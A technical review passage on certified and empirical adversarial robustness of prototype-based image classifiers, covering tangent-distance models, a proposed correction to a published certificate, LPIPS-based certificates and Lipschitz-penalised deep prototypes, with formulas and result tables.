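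The simplest description is an interval for each value. Suppose an ℓ∞ attacker can change both coordinates of the running example's input by up to ε. The squared distance to the right-class point is then at most (1 + ε)² + (3 + ε)², and the squared distance to the wrong-class point is at least 2(3 − ε)². The first bound is below the second only when ε is under 0.4, although the true ℓ∞ radius is 1.0. The intervals underestimate the radius because they let the second coordinate rise for one distance and fall for the other.

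SAVer therefore combines intervals with affine forms, which record how each value depends on every input coordinate. In the example, if the two coordinates change by e₁ and e₂, the squared distances are 10 + 2e₁ + 6e₂ and 18 − 6e₁ + 6e₂, each plus a remainder between 0 and 2ε². Subtracting one from the other cancels the e₂ terms, and the certified radius rises to 0.83. For simplicity, this example compares the squared distances directly. A full analysis also has to pass them through the exponential, which loses some precision. Abstract interpretation thus automatically recovers part of the cancellation that is lost in Theorem 2, but it has to track one coefficient per pixel for every value it computes.

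A Gaussian process classifier also compares the input with stored training points. It derives a probability for each class from the similarities, and this probability also reflects how uncertain the model is where it has seen little data. Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes*, set out to compute the lowest and highest class probability over a whole region around a test point. In a two-class problem, if the lowest probability of the right class is above one half, no change within the region alters the label. They tested the method on artificial two-dimensional data, a spam data set and a subset of MNIST, and found that more accurate approximations in training made the classifier more robust.

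*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (Patanè and Blaas, 2021) refines such bounds by branch and bound. The algorithm computes a lower and an upper limit for the prediction over the region. If they are too far apart, it splits the region and repeats the calculation on each part, where the limits are tighter. The user can stop at any time and still have a valid guarantee, and the algorithm comes within any chosen precision of the true values in finitely many steps. More computing time can't tighten the bounds in Theorems 1 and 2, because they are closed formulas.

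The number of steps can be enormous, though. Halving the range of every pixel of an MNIST image once produces 2⁷⁸⁴ parts, so an algorithm of this kind is practical only if a few well-chosen splits are enough. The same approach should in principle work for CBC, whose scores are also sums of simple functions of distance. Each bound would take little time to compute, because CBC would use 20 components instead of thousands of training points.

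In *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, Smith, Grosse and colleagues (2019) bound an attacker's ability to turn a confident correct classification into a confident mistake, which they regard as the main threat. Their bound holds for the entire input domain, including inputs that nobody has collected yet, whereas certified accuracy covers only the images in a test set. The bound excludes attacks that push an ambiguous image just across the decision boundary, which count in full towards the adversarial radius. The two kinds of figure are therefore not comparable, even for the same classifier.

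## Prototypes that are subspaces: the tangent distance

A stored image matches only one way of writing a digit. If someone writes the same 4 with a slight tilt, many pixels change and the Euclidean distance to the stored 4 grows, although a person barely notices the difference. The tangent distance avoids this by replacing the stored image with a flat subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent) that contains the image and many variations of it. A classifier then measures the distance from an input to the nearest point of the subspace.

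Using subspaces as prototypes makes CBC much more accurate and better at withstanding attacks, but it also produces the widest gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy. On MNIST, CBC with squared tangent distances reaches 95.9% accuracy on clean inputs and 84.5% under AutoAttack at ε = 1 in ℓ2, but its certified accuracy is 0.0%. Generalized tangent LVQ (GTLVQ) uses the same kind of subspace but derives its certificate from the hypothesis margin. It reaches 81.4% accuracy under attack and 63.7% certified accuracy.

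### From a point to a subspace

A subspace S consists of all points w + Wθ. Here w is an image, the columns of W are r directions of length 1 at right angles to one another, and θ is any list of r numbers. The tangent distance is

$$d_T(x, S) = \min_\theta \|x - w - W\theta\|_2 = \|(I - WW^T)(x - w)\|_2$$

The product WWᵀ(x − w) is the part of x − w that lies along the subspace. Subtracting it leaves only the part perpendicular to the subspace, so moving x along the subspace does not change the distance.

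In the running example, suppose we replace the right-class prototype at (0, 0) and the wrong-class one at (4, 0) with vertical lines through those points. The input (1, 3) is then at distance 1 from the right-class line and 3 from the wrong-class one, because its height no longer affects the distances. The boundary is still the line x = 2 and the true radius is still 1, but the hypothesis margin rises from 0.54 to (3 − 1)/2 = 1, which equals the true radius.

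The tangent distance is named after the tangent, a straight line that touches a curve. As an image rotates, it traces a curve through the space of all images, and the tangent to that curve approximates small rotations. A subspace with several directions can cover combinations of rotation, shift and stroke thickness, but only for small changes, because the curve soon bends away from the subspace.

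GTLVQ learns its directions from data. In their 2020 experiments, Saralajew and colleagues set the images w by clustering each class, then initialized W with the directions in which the training images closest to each w varied most. They trained on images randomly shifted by up to 2 pixels and rotated by up to 15 degrees, so that the subspaces could capture these variations. The tangent models in the 2024 CBC experiments started from random numbers and were trained only on unaltered images. Both sets of MNIST models used 12 directions per subspace.

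The columns of W have to stay orthonormal (unit length and at right angles to each other) for the formula to hold. If one column grew to length 2 during training, the formula would triple any change along that column's direction instead of removing it, and a certificate based on it would be invalid. Training code has to correct W after every update or store it in a form that is always orthonormal.

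A subspace also extends infinitely, so it contains points that look nothing like a digit, and the classifier treats them as perfect matches. An appendix to the 2024 paper describes a variant that limits how far the match may lie from w. The limit matters little for robustness to small changes, but matters for inputs far from the training data.

### GTLVQ's certificate

Like GLVQ, GTLVQ minimizes a loss on d₊ and d₋, but here these are tangent distances. Saralajew and colleagues describe it as a nearest prototype classifier with infinitely many prototypes, since every point in a subspace has that subspace's label. Their 2020 theorem on the hypothesis margin explicitly allows infinitely many prototypes, so half the difference between the two tangent distances is a valid certified radius.

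The next table compares their Euclidean GLVQ and GTLVQ models, at ε = 1.58 on MNIST and 36/255 on CIFAR-10. The attack is Carlini–Wagner.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ, MNIST | 2.0 million | 95.81% | 67.58% | 34.39% |
| GTLVQ, MNIST | 1.0 million | 97.08% | 74.14% | 44.68% |
| GLVQ, CIFAR-10 | 3.9 million | 48.59% | 41.60% | 38.10% |
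| GTLVQ, CIFAR-10 | 3.1 million | 59.47% | 50.98% | 44.04% |

GTLVQ does better on every measure with fewer parameters, so size does not explain its advantage here. In the 2024 experiments, size could explain part of the tangent models' advantage. Each model there has 20 prototypes or components whichever distance it uses, but a subspace with 12 directions takes as much storage as 13 images, so the tangent models are about 13 times as large as the Euclidean ones.

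The margin also seems to be tighter with subspaces. In the 2024 results at ε = 1, the certificate covers 78% of the images that GTLVQ still labels correctly under AutoAttack, compared with 54% for GLVQ. This may be because differences along the subspaces no longer loosen the margin, as in the example with two vertical lines. Twelve directions are few out of 784, but training can choose the ones in which images of a class vary most.

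However, the margin is not always exact. Suppose the right-class subspace is the vertical line through (0, 0) and the wrong-class subspace is the horizontal line through the same point. The input (1, 3) is again at distances 1 and 3, so the margin is 1. But the input has to move sideways to get away from the vertical line and down to get closer to the horizontal one, so the nearest boundary point is (2, 2), at distance 1.41.

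This boundary is made of straight lines, but the boundary between two subspaces is usually curved. The squared tangent distance equals ‖x − w‖² − ‖Wᵀ(x − w)‖². Subtracting the squared distances to two subspaces cancels ‖x‖² but not the terms that contain their different matrices W. The quadratic programs that gave exact radii for Euclidean prototypes therefore do not apply to the tangent distance.

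GTLVQ's guarantee is much weaker against ℓ∞ attackers. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, Saralajew and colleagues found that GTLVQ kept 86.0% accuracy under attack, but converting its ℓ2 margins into ℓ∞ guarantees certified no images. The conversion requires an ℓ2 margin of 2.8. Subspaces probably make such large margins rarer, because they shorten the distances to wrong classes as well as to the right one. At ε = 0.3, the attack reduced accuracy to 0.8%.

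### Theorem 3 and its factor of one half

For CBC with tangent distances, the certificate is Theorem 3 of the 2024 paper. It is the formula of Theorem 1 (the bound for plain distances) with half the temperature, which halves every certified radius. The proof bounds how much a change δ can alter the tangent distance, and it applies the triangle inequality twice:

1. Moving the input by δ changes its distance to any fixed point by at most ‖δ‖.
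2. The nearest point of the subspace moves too, by ‖Wᵀδ‖, which is also at most ‖δ‖.

Adding the two gives a limit of 2‖δ‖. With squared tangent distances, the same doubling halves the radius from Theorem 2.

The limit of 2‖δ‖ is never reached, because the proof adds together the worst cases for two different directions of movement. When the input moves along the subspace, the nearest point moves with it and the distance stays the same. When the input moves at right angles to the subspace, the nearest point stays where it is and the distance changes by up to ‖δ‖.

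A shorter argument, which does not appear in the 2024 paper, removes the factor. Let s be the point of S nearest to x. The subspace still contains s after the input has moved, so the new distance to S cannot exceed the new distance to s:

$$d_T(x+\delta, S) \;\le\; \|x+\delta-s\| \;\le\; \|x-s\| + \|\delta\| \;=\; d_T(x,S) + \|\delta\|$$

The same argument, starting from x + δ and moving by −δ, gives d_T(x, S) ≤ d_T(x + δ, S) + ‖δ‖. The tangent distance therefore changes by at most ‖δ‖, as the distance to a single point does. The proofs of Theorems 1 and 2 use only this property of the distance, so both theorems hold for tangent distances with the full temperature.

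This argument works for any fixed set S that contains a nearest point to every input, even if S is not flat. This includes the limited subspaces in the 2024 appendix.

The 2020 theorem already implied the better constant for GTLVQ. In the example with two vertical lines, a CBC with one component per class, plain distances, a shared temperature and no negative reasoning gives the same labels as GTLVQ. The hypothesis margin certifies a radius of 1.0, while Theorem 3 certifies 0.5.

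### The certified figures without the factor

Without the factor, every certified radius doubles. An image with a certified radius of 0.5 under Theorem 3 has a radius of 1 under the corrected bound, so the share of images certified in the paper at ε = 0.5 is the correct share at ε = 1, and the networks don't have to be retrained or re-run. The table gives percentages at ε = 1, so its last column contains the figures published for ε = 0.5, except for GTLVQ, whose certificate never had the factor.

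| Model | Distance | Temperatures | Accuracy | Attacked | Certified, as published | Certified, without the factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBC | squared | separate | 95.9 | 84.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CBC | squared | shared | 96.0 | 84.9 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| CBC | plain | separate | 92.5 | 78.8 | 2.3 | 54.0 |
| CBC | plain | shared | 93.5 | 80.6 | 16.0 | 63.7 |
| Robust CBC | squared | separate | 91.9 | 70.8 | 1.6 | 40.7 |
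| Robust CBC | plain | separate | 89.8 | 73.7 | 29.3 | 61.0 |
| GTLVQ | squared | none | 94.1 | 81.4 | 63.7 | 63.7 |

These corrections assume that the published certified figures include the factor, which is likely but unconfirmed. The paper cites only Theorem 2 when describing the calculation. But it also attributes the low certified accuracy of the tangent models to the extra use of the triangle inequality in Theorem 3, an explanation that makes sense only if the calculation used the factor. The model page that Saralajew and colleagues published doesn't show whether the calculation used it, because the page covers only versions of CBC built on deep networks and contains no code for the certificate. If the calculation left the factor out, the published figures are already correct and no doubling is needed.

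The corrected figures are at least plausible. Any figure above the same network's accuracy under attack would have to be wrong, and none is. CBC with plain distances and a shared temperature also comes within a point of GTLVQ on all three measures. With Euclidean distances, CBC and GLVQ are also close in certified accuracy, at 36.0% and 32.3%. The published tangent figures, 16.0% and 63.7%, are far apart even though the two classifiers do almost equally well under attack.

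The correction also reverses a comparison in the paper. Robust CBC, the version trained to increase its own certified radius, has a published certified accuracy of 15.2% with squared Euclidean distances and 1.6% with squared tangent distances, so subspaces appear to make the guarantee worse. Removing the factor raises the tangent figure to 40.7%. With plain distances, the Euclidean figure is 35.0%, and removing the factor raises the tangent figure from 29.3% to 61.0%. After the correction, subspaces improve certified accuracy as well as accuracy under attack.

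At ε = 1.58, the corrected certified accuracy is the share of images that Theorem 3 certifies at 0.79. The published results don't include this share, but it lies between the shares at 0.5 and 1. For Robust CBC with plain tangent distances, that is between 29.3% and 61.0%, compared with the 3.3% in the paper. GTLVQ reaches 35.5% at the same ε.

The factor may have affected training too. In Robust CBC, increasing an image's computed radius beyond 1.58 no longer lowers the loss. If that radius included the factor, the training target was in effect 3.16, twice the customary MNIST perturbation size. Such an excessive target could explain part of the tangent version's lower accuracy, which was 4 points below the ordinary CBC's on clean images and nearly 14 points below it under attack. Retraining with the corrected bound would test this.

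### Why the most accurate certified network stays near zero

For CBC with squared tangent distances, the correction makes almost no difference because a step in Theorem 2 treats every component as if it were the farthest one. This step also weakened the certificate for Euclidean CBC.

The two vertical lines illustrate how much each step loses. The squared distances are 1 and 9, and the farther line is at distance 3. With one component per class and a shared temperature, the certified radii are:

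| Certificate, squared tangent distances | Radius |
|---|---|
| Theorem 2 with the factor of one half | 0.26 |
| Theorem 2 without the factor | 0.53 |
| Separate worst case for each component | 1.00 |
| True radius | 1.00 |

The separate worst case lets each distance change by ‖δ‖ before squaring it, so the certified radius is where (1 + b)² equals (3 − b)². This calculation needs only the inequality proved above, but the 2024 paper does not include it, so the exact robust accuracy of its 95.9% network could be between roughly 0% and 84.5%. The version with plain distances and a shared temperature has a narrower range, from 63.7% to 80.6%. The squared version does better under attack, which makes a true value near zero unlikely, but the two networks were trained separately, so a bound for one does not apply to the other.

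## A certificate in a perceptual distance

Voráček and Hein's prototype classifiers reached 49.2% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 when comparing raw pixels and 80.3% when comparing features of a neural network. They certified the feature-based classifier on 40.5% of the test images, but the certificate covers only changes that keep an image within a limited distance of the original under a perceptual distance called LPIPS. A small change to the pixels can be a large change in LPIPS, so an attacker who changes each pixel by at most 8/255, the usual limit, can still reduce this classifier's accuracy to 0%.

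### From pixels to features

A small shift can produce a large pixel distance between images that look alike, just as tilting a digit can. Take an image of black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide. Shifting it sideways by one pixel changes every pixel by 1, the largest possible change, although the pattern looks the same. A plain grey image differs from the original by only 0.5 at every pixel, so in any pixel norm it is half as far from the original as the shifted image is. Photographs of the same kind of object differ in position, colour and background, and all of these differences add to the pixel distance.

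Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) introduced LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. They showed people a reference image and two distorted versions, asked which version was more similar to the reference, and found that the inner features of image networks match human judgements much better than older formulas do. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) later selected the cases in which all the human judges agreed. LPIPS matched the judges' choice in 92.4% of these cases, compared with 79.7% for Euclidean pixel distance.

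The calculation uses a fixed network, usually AlexNet, an early image classifier:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the outputs of five layers. Each layer gives a grid of positions, with a list of numbers (one per channel) at each position.
2. Scale the list at each position to length 1.
3. Divide it by √(HW), where H and W are the height and width of that layer's grid, so that large grids do not dominate.
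4. Join all the lists into one long vector φ(x).

The LPIPS distance between two images is then an ordinary Euclidean distance:

$$d(x, y) = \|\phi(x) - \phi(y)\|_2$$

The original version also weights the channels to fit human judgements, but Voráček and Hein leave them unweighted. With five layers of non-negative features, the distance can't exceed √10 ≈ 3.16. If a distance of 0.5 is spread evenly over all layers and positions, each feature vector rotates by about 13°.

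### Prototypes on a sphere

Voráček and Hein place their prototypes directly in feature space and give an image x the label of the prototype closest to φ(x). Since LPIPS is the Euclidean distance in that space, the hyperplane formula for pixel prototypes applies unchanged and gives a certified LPIPS radius.

This bound is valid but loose, because it assumes the attacker can move φ(x) anywhere, while real feature vectors are much more restricted. The scaling puts the list at each position on a sphere of radius 1/√(HW), and no entry is negative because AlexNet replaces negative outputs with zero.

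In a network with one layer, one position and two channels, every feature vector lies on a quarter of a circle of radius 1. Suppose an image's features and a right-class prototype are both at (1, 0), and a wrong-class prototype is at (0.2, 0), which is possible because learned prototypes need not lie on the circle. The boundary is the vertical line at 0.6, so the hyperplane bound is 0.4. But the point (0.6, 0) is inside the circle, so no image can have those features. The nearest point on both the circle and the boundary is (0.6, 0.8), at distance 0.89, so the certified radius more than doubles.

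With many positions the problem is harder, because a sphere is not a convex set. Voráček and Hein therefore settle for the lower bound from a dual problem. Let z = φ(x), let u be a right-class prototype and v a wrong-class one, and write a = v − u and c = (‖v‖² − ‖u‖²)/2. A feature vector t is at least as close to v as to u when a·t ≥ c. With L layers, both t and z have squared length L, so

$$\|t - z\|^2 = 2L - 2\,t\cdot z$$

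The attacker therefore wants t·z to be as large as possible. For any number λ ≥ 0, adding λ(a·t − c) cannot make it smaller, because a successful attack has a·t ≥ c. This gives a limit that no longer depends on t:

$$t\cdot z \;\le\; t\cdot(z + \lambda a) - \lambda c \;\le\; \sum_p r_p\,\big\|(z_p + \lambda a_p)^+\big\|_2 - \lambda c$$

Here p runs over all positions in all layers, $r_p$ is the radius of the sphere at that position, and the plus sign means that negative entries become zero. That step uses the fact that t has no negative entries. Every λ gives a valid limit, and a simple one-dimensional search finds the best one:

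$$\|t - z\| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\,2L - 2\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\Big(\sum_p r_p\,\big\|(z_p + \lambda a_p)^+\big\|_2 - \lambda c\Big)}$$

In the quarter-circle example, the best λ is 1.25, the expression in brackets is 0.6, and the bound of √0.8 ≈ 0.89 is exact. (The paper prints both λ terms with the opposite sign. That formula would give a radius of zero for every correctly classified image, so the published results must come from the correct version.) The min-max rule for pixel prototypes then turns these bounds into a certified radius.

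### Results at an LPIPS distance of 0.5

Voráček and Hein compare their classifier with networks from *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020), which proposed LPIPS as a threat model. Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a defence that would also work against kinds of attack not used in training. They trained ResNet-50 networks, a common type of image classifier, on adversarial examples within a limited LPIPS distance.

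Their strongest attack is the Lagrangian perceptual attack, or LPA. It maximizes

$$\text{margin loss} \;-\; \lambda \max\big(0,\; d(x, x') - \varepsilon\big)$$

where x′ is the altered image and the margin loss is the Carlini–Wagner loss. The second term penalizes images outside the allowed LPIPS distance. LPA starts with a small λ and multiplies it by 10 when the result is too far away. If the final image is still outside the limit, a projection step pulls it back. A second attack, perceptual PGD, takes steps of a fixed LPIPS size and projects after each one.

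The table gives percentages for CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5. Voráček and Hein don't print a radius beside their figures, but they compare them directly with results that Laidlaw and colleagues obtained at 0.5.

| Classifier | Clean | Perceptual PGD | LPA | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual prototypes | 80.3 | – | 70.3 | 40.5 |
| ResNet-50, perceptual training with AlexNet's features | 71.6 | 26.6 | 9.8 | – |
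| ResNet-50, perceptual training with its own features | 82.4 | 13.1 | 2.1 | – |
| ResNet-50, ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial training | 86.8 | 1.6 | 0.0 | – |

The prototypes' lower bound of 40.5% is far above the best network's upper bound of 9.8%. No better attack or proof could reverse that order if both papers measured distance with the same AlexNet, but it is unclear whether they did. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an AlexNet on CIFAR-10 for perceptual training, while Voráček and Hein don't specify what data theirs was trained on. If it was also CIFAR-10, its features already contained information about the ten classes, which would help to explain the 80.3%.

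The comparison also favours the prototypes by design. They classify with the same features that limit the attacker, so a small move in LPIPS can change their distances only slightly. A ResNet-50 computes different features, which can change a lot while AlexNet's hardly change. Laidlaw and colleagues measured this effect on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. The better version of LPA left 39.6% accuracy when it was limited to a distance of 0.25 in the network's own features, and 2.4% when it was limited to 0.5 in AlexNet's. The second limit was doubled because AlexNet's distances tend to be about twice as large. Much of the prototypes' lead may therefore come from using the same features as the threat model.

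### The 30 points between proof and attack

The prototype classifier's exact robust accuracy at 0.5 is between 40.5% and 70.3%. The proof probably allows many feature vectors that no image produces, which would explain some of the gap. Features at neighbouring positions come from overlapping parts of the image, and each layer's features are computed from the previous layer's, but the proof lets the features at each position in each layer move independently on their own sphere. Voráček and Hein considered requiring t to be the feature vector of a real image, but found this computationally intractable. Like the min-max bound for pixels, the proof also considers only one right-class prototype at a time.

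The attack may also account for some of the gap. In the ImageNet-100 test where the network's own features set the limit, changing only the projection step of LPA changed the accuracy from 39.6% to 53.8%. The weaker projection in that test worked better with AlexNet's features. An attack on the perceptual prototypes resembles this test because the same features classify the image and limit the attacker, so 70.3% could be well above the true value. Voráček and Hein report no second perceptual attack. *MultiRobustBench* (2023), a benchmark for robustness to several kinds of attack, counts an image as robust only if both LPA and perceptual PGD fail, and tests LPIPS limits up to 0.5 in steps of 0.025.

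### The same classifier under pixel attacks

Laidlaw and colleagues found that perceptual training also protects against attacks in pixel norms. Voráček and Hein tested whether this was true of their prototypes. The next table compares their prototypes with the 2020 GLVQ model, which uses Euclidean pixel prototypes and has an ordinary accuracy of only 48.6%, and with the ResNet-50 that scored 9.8% under LPA.

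| Attack | Size | Perceptual prototypes, attacked | GLVQ on pixels, exact | ResNet-50, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 1/255 | 49% | – | – |
| | 2/255 | 23% | 35.2% | – |
| | 4/255 | 2% | – | – |
| | 8/255 | 0% | – | 28.7% |
| ℓ2 | 0.14 | 51% | 41.5% | – |
| | 0.25 | 29% | 37.9% | – |
| | 0.5 | 5% | – | – |
| | 1 | 0% | – | 33.3% |

At 2/255, the perceptual prototypes are already less robust than GLVQ, although they are far more accurate on clean images. Compared with the ResNet-50, they are much more robust in LPIPS but much less robust in both pixel norms.

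Together with the certificate, these figures show that small pixel changes can exceed the certified LPIPS distance. No change within an LPIPS distance of 0.5 can fool the classifier on the certified 40.5% of images, but changes of at most 2/255 per pixel left only 23% of all images correctly classified. For at least 17.5% of the images (40.5% minus 23%), such a change must therefore have moved the image by more than 0.5 in LPIPS. At 4/255, the same subtraction gives at least 38.5%.

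Measurements by Laidlaw and colleagues agree with this. They generated CIFAR-10 adversarial examples with ℓ∞, ℓ2, recolouring and spatial attacks (which shift pixels slightly instead of changing their values). The average LPIPS distance from the originals was 1.13, more than twice the 0.5 used for testing. They trained the network in the last column with a limit of 1, and they say its robustness carried over so well because this limit is close to the average. Voráček and Hein call it an open question whether robustness in LPIPS leads to robustness in other threat models. There is little reason to expect this at a limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, because typical pixel attacks exceed that limit.

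### Whether LPIPS itself can be fooled

A certificate in LPIPS is useful only if LPIPS is small for the changes that people overlook. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this by showing people pairs of ImageNet-100 images, one original and one altered, for a second each. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths, the average LPIPS distance correlated strongly with how often people called the images different (r = 0.94). But changes with similar LPIPS distances could differ in visibility. At an LPIPS limit of 0.5, people noticed 27% of the changes made by LPA and 9% of those made by perceptual PGD. They noticed 11% of ℓ∞ changes of 4/255, and called 4.1% of identical pairs different.

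An average over ordinary adversarial examples also doesn't show what happens when someone attacks the distance itself. Kettunen and colleagues (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, made images that looked very different from an original but had a small LPIPS distance from it. A classifier certified on that original would have to give all of them the same label, even if a person would not. They also made tiny changes that produced large LPIPS distances, up to 3.1 times the average distance between two images in the data set. A certificate does not cover such changes, although an attacker would prefer them. E-LPIPS, which averages the distance over many random transformations of the images, reduced both problems.

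Ghildyal and Liu attacked similarity judgements. They took cases where a distance and human judges had rated the same image as more similar to a reference, then altered that image until the distance rated the other one as more similar. With PGD changes of less than 4/255 per pixel, they reversed 78% of the judgements made with LPIPS but only 24% of those made with Euclidean pixel distance. Changing a single pixel reversed 82% of the LPIPS judgements and 43% of the Euclidean ones. LPIPS is closer than Euclidean distance to human judgement on ordinary images, but it is much easier to manipulate.

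Two later papers by Ghazanfari and colleagues try to make perceptual distances robust. *R-LPIPS* (2023) adversarially trains the features behind LPIPS. *LipSim* (2023) uses a network whose features can't move farther than the pixels do in ℓ2, so a certificate for a similarity judgement also holds for pixel changes. LPIPS on an ordinary AlexNet lacks this property, so the prototypes' certificate does not convert into a useful pixel radius.

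Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* that both methods lose a lot of accuracy on unaltered images. They instead adversarially fine-tuned CLIP, a large network trained on images and their captions. On NIGHTS, a set of human similarity judgements, one version of CLIP agreed with people in 85.1% of cases without an attack and 0.0% under ℓ∞ changes of 4/255. After fine-tuning, the figures were 91.1% and 71.8%. The training made the distance both more robust and closer to human judgement, whereas adversarial training usually lowers a classifier's accuracy on unaltered images.

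## Prototypes on top of a deep network

The perceptual prototypes had a certificate in feature space, but small pixel changes could still fool them. Any classifier that compares deep features can have this problem, because a margin between features has no fixed scale. If we multiply every feature and every prototype by 100, the labels stay the same and the hypothesis margin becomes 100 times larger, but the classifier is no harder to attack. To turn the margin into a guarantee about pixels, we also need a limit on how much the network can stretch distances.

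### From a feature radius to an input radius

Let φ be the network that turns an image x into features. Suppose the classifier on top gives the same label to every feature vector within a distance r of φ(x). Suppose also that φ has Lipschitz constant L around x, meaning that ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖ for every change δ smaller than r/L. Then no change smaller than r/L can alter the label, because

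$$\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\| \;\le\; L\,\|\delta\| \;<\; L\cdot\frac{r}{L} \;=\; r$$

With r = 1 and L = 10, the certified input radius is 0.1. Multiplying the features by 100 raises r to 100 and L to 1,000, so the input radius is still 0.1.

Khan and colleagues prove this result for any pair of distances and call it "somewhat trivial". The radius r can come from the hypothesis margin or, for Euclidean features, from the larger hyperplane bound.

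### A penalty on sampled stretching

To make L small, Khan and colleagues add a penalty to the network's usual training loss. For each training image $x_i$, they create a neighbour $y_i$ by adding Gaussian noise, and they penalize

$$\Big[\,\|\phi(x_i)-\phi(y_i)\|^2 - L^2\,\|x_i-y_i\|^2\,\Big]_+$$

The plus sign means that negative values count as zero, so the penalty applies only when the network stretches the distance by more than L. They set L to 0.032 and give the penalty a weight of 10. The penalty requires one extra pass through the network per batch, far less computation than adversarial training.

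They test small convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. They first train each network with a linear output layer, then freeze the network and compare three classifiers, or heads, on the same features: the linear layer, a linear support vector machine (SVM), and GLVQ with one prototype per class. The GLVQ prototypes are images that pass through the network, so a person can still look at them. With and without the penalty, this makes six models. The table gives their ordinary accuracy in percent, first without the penalty and then with it.

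| Head | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.24 / 98.36 | 78.97 / 76.31 | 73.20 / 65.19 |
| SVM | 98.34 / 98.46 | 78.79 / 76.82 | 78.14 / 68.35 |
| GLVQ | 97.82 / 98.09 | 79.18 / 76.49 | 76.40 / 67.19 |

GLVQ is about as accurate as the other heads. The penalty lowers accuracy by two to three points on CIFAR-10 and eight to ten on Imagenette, but not at all on MNIST.

### Results under attack

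On MNIST, GLVQ with the penalty keeps 52.9% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.20 in ℓ∞, while all three models without the penalty fall close to zero. Under the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM), it keeps about 81% at the same ε, so PGD finds adversarial examples that FGSM misses for more than a quarter of the images.

On MNIST, the penalty also raises the mean ℓ2 size of the smallest change that the Carlini–Wagner attack finds, from 1.57 to 2.93 for GLVQ and from 0.91 to 1.79 for the linear and SVM heads. On CIFAR-10, the mean for GLVQ is 0.194 with or without the penalty. On Imagenette, it rises from 0.387 to 0.414, but the results for the unpenalized linear and SVM heads differed by 0.08 to 0.10 between two runs, so this increase may be noise.

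The theorem is no reason to prefer GLVQ to an SVM, since both have a margin in feature space. Under PGD, GLVQ with the penalty does best on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the penalized SVM does best on Imagenette while accuracies are still substantial. Khan and colleagues write in one place that the penalty clearly helps the other two heads against small changes on CIFAR-10, but in another that it doesn't help them.

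Shallow prototypes are a demanding comparison on MNIST. The 2020 GLVQ model with ℓ∞ distance has a certified accuracy of 80.8% at ε = 0.3, well above the 52.9% that the deep model keeps at the smaller ε of 0.20. In ℓ2, the pixel prototypes of Voráček and Hein have an exact mean radius of 1.99. Deep GLVQ without the penalty has a mean radius of at most 1.57, so adding an unconstrained network apparently made prototypes less robust, for half a point more accuracy. With the penalty, the upper bound of 2.93 leaves the comparison open. (The deep models' figures come from held-out training images and not from the standard test set, which should matter little.)

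### Why these results are empirical

Dividing a feature margin by 0.032 would not give a valid certificate, because the networks often exceed that limit. Khan and colleagues measured how often, using the same kind of noisy pairs as in training:

| Data set | Violations, weight 1 | Violations, weight 10 | Violations, weight 100 | Mean stretch, weight 10 | Accuracy, weight 1 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
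| MNIST | 86.7% | 25.2% | 4.1% | 0.028 | 98.47%, 98.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 95.2% | 40.1% | 0.081 | 78.12%, 67.00% |
| Imagenette | 98.3% | 55.1% | 13.1% | 0.041 | 76.36%, 30.69% |

A larger weight reduces the violations but never removes them, and on Imagenette it ruins the classifier. The paper therefore describes the robustness as empirical throughout.

Even zero violations would prove little, because random noise rarely points in the direction an attacker would choose. If the MNIST network, which has 784 inputs and 16 features, were linear, it could stretch distances in at most 16 independent directions, and random noise would lie mostly outside them. An average stretch of 0.028 would then imply a true Lipschitz constant of at least 0.20 and possibly as high as about 1, so a radius computed with L = 0.032 would be at least six times too large. The real network isn't linear, but it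 responds almost linearly to small changes.

The choice of attacks is a second source of uncertainty. PGD ran from a single random start, for 40 steps on MNIST and 20 on the other data sets, and Khan and colleagues leave AutoAttack to future work. AutoAttack's targeted attacks would try every wrong class in turn, which is how Tramèr and colleagues broke the fixed class centres of Pang and colleagues. Its Square Attack would also be useful because it was the strongest of the four attacks on robust MNIST networks. The 52.9% is somewhat more credible because the attack maximized the GLVQ loss, which doesn't change when the features are rescaled and has no softmax to saturate. But the attacks on the other heads used cross-entropy, so some of the differences between heads may be due to the attacks.

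An earlier conference paper by Khalid and Paaßen, *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training*, has the same theorem and reports that GLVQ with the penalty was consistently the most robust of four models under FGSM. It used L = 1, but the later paper found that the penalty is almost inactive at any L above about 0.7, so the penalty should have made little difference. The later paper also reports that in preliminary experiments with L = 1, the attack mistakenly maximized the penalty along with the classification loss, which made the models look much more robust than they were. If the conference results came from those experiments, this mistake would explain the penalty's apparent benefit.

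### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

A network applies its layers one after another, so its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, and for most activation functions it is 1. In an ordinary trained network, this product is usually far too large to give a useful certificate.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) describes three ways to control the network's Lipschitz constant. First, a penalty can push each weight matrix towards an orthogonal one, which preserves lengths, but this gives no strict bound on the constant. Second, a formula can turn any matrix of free parameters into an orthogonal one. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal for every square matrix θ. Third, the training algorithm can start with orthogonal matrices and take only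 steps that keep them orthogonal.

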